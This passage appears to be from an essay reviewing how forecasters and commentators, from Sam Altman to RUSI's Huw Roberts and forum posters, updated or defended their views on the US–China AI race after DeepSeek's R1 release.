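Few forecasters have written that R1 changed their view, and fewer have said by how much. Among the heads of companies, Sam Altman came closest to doing so when he told Reddit users that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than before. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the perception that China was far behind, but they did not say how far behind they had thought it was.

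The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* asked people directly, and most of the answers were defensive. One commenter, Garrison, denied having made a bad prediction. He had questioned whether China was racing to build AGI, and R1 did not show that it was. He conceded that part of a sceptical comment he had shared "doesn't hold up as well", and that DeepSeek had "changed the landscape a lot". He also said that dramatic action, such as gathering large amounts of computing power into a state project, would persuade him that a government was racing. This is a useful standard, which China does not seem to have met.

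Another commenter had assumed that DeepSeek was merely distilling OpenAI's models, but dropped that assumption during the discussion. A third asked whether anyone had ever said that China could not follow closely behind. Some people had, including Toner and colleagues in 2023, so this defence works only for those who had made a narrower claim.

In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts argued that R1 was not a turning point and should not change anyone's view of who was winning. Roberts thought China was unlikely to surpass the United States in the medium term if progress still depended on scale. RUSI had also published the opposite reading of what R1 meant for chips. Nearly two years later, no Chinese model has taken the overall lead, so Roberts's forecast has held up. But it was fairly safe, since China could close most of the gap without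 contradicting it.

Some people revised their views of the US lead later. Zakaria said in July 2026 that America had seemed to be "pulling farther and farther ahead" in recent months, and that GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 had ended that illusion. R1 had already ended a very similar illusion 18 months earlier.
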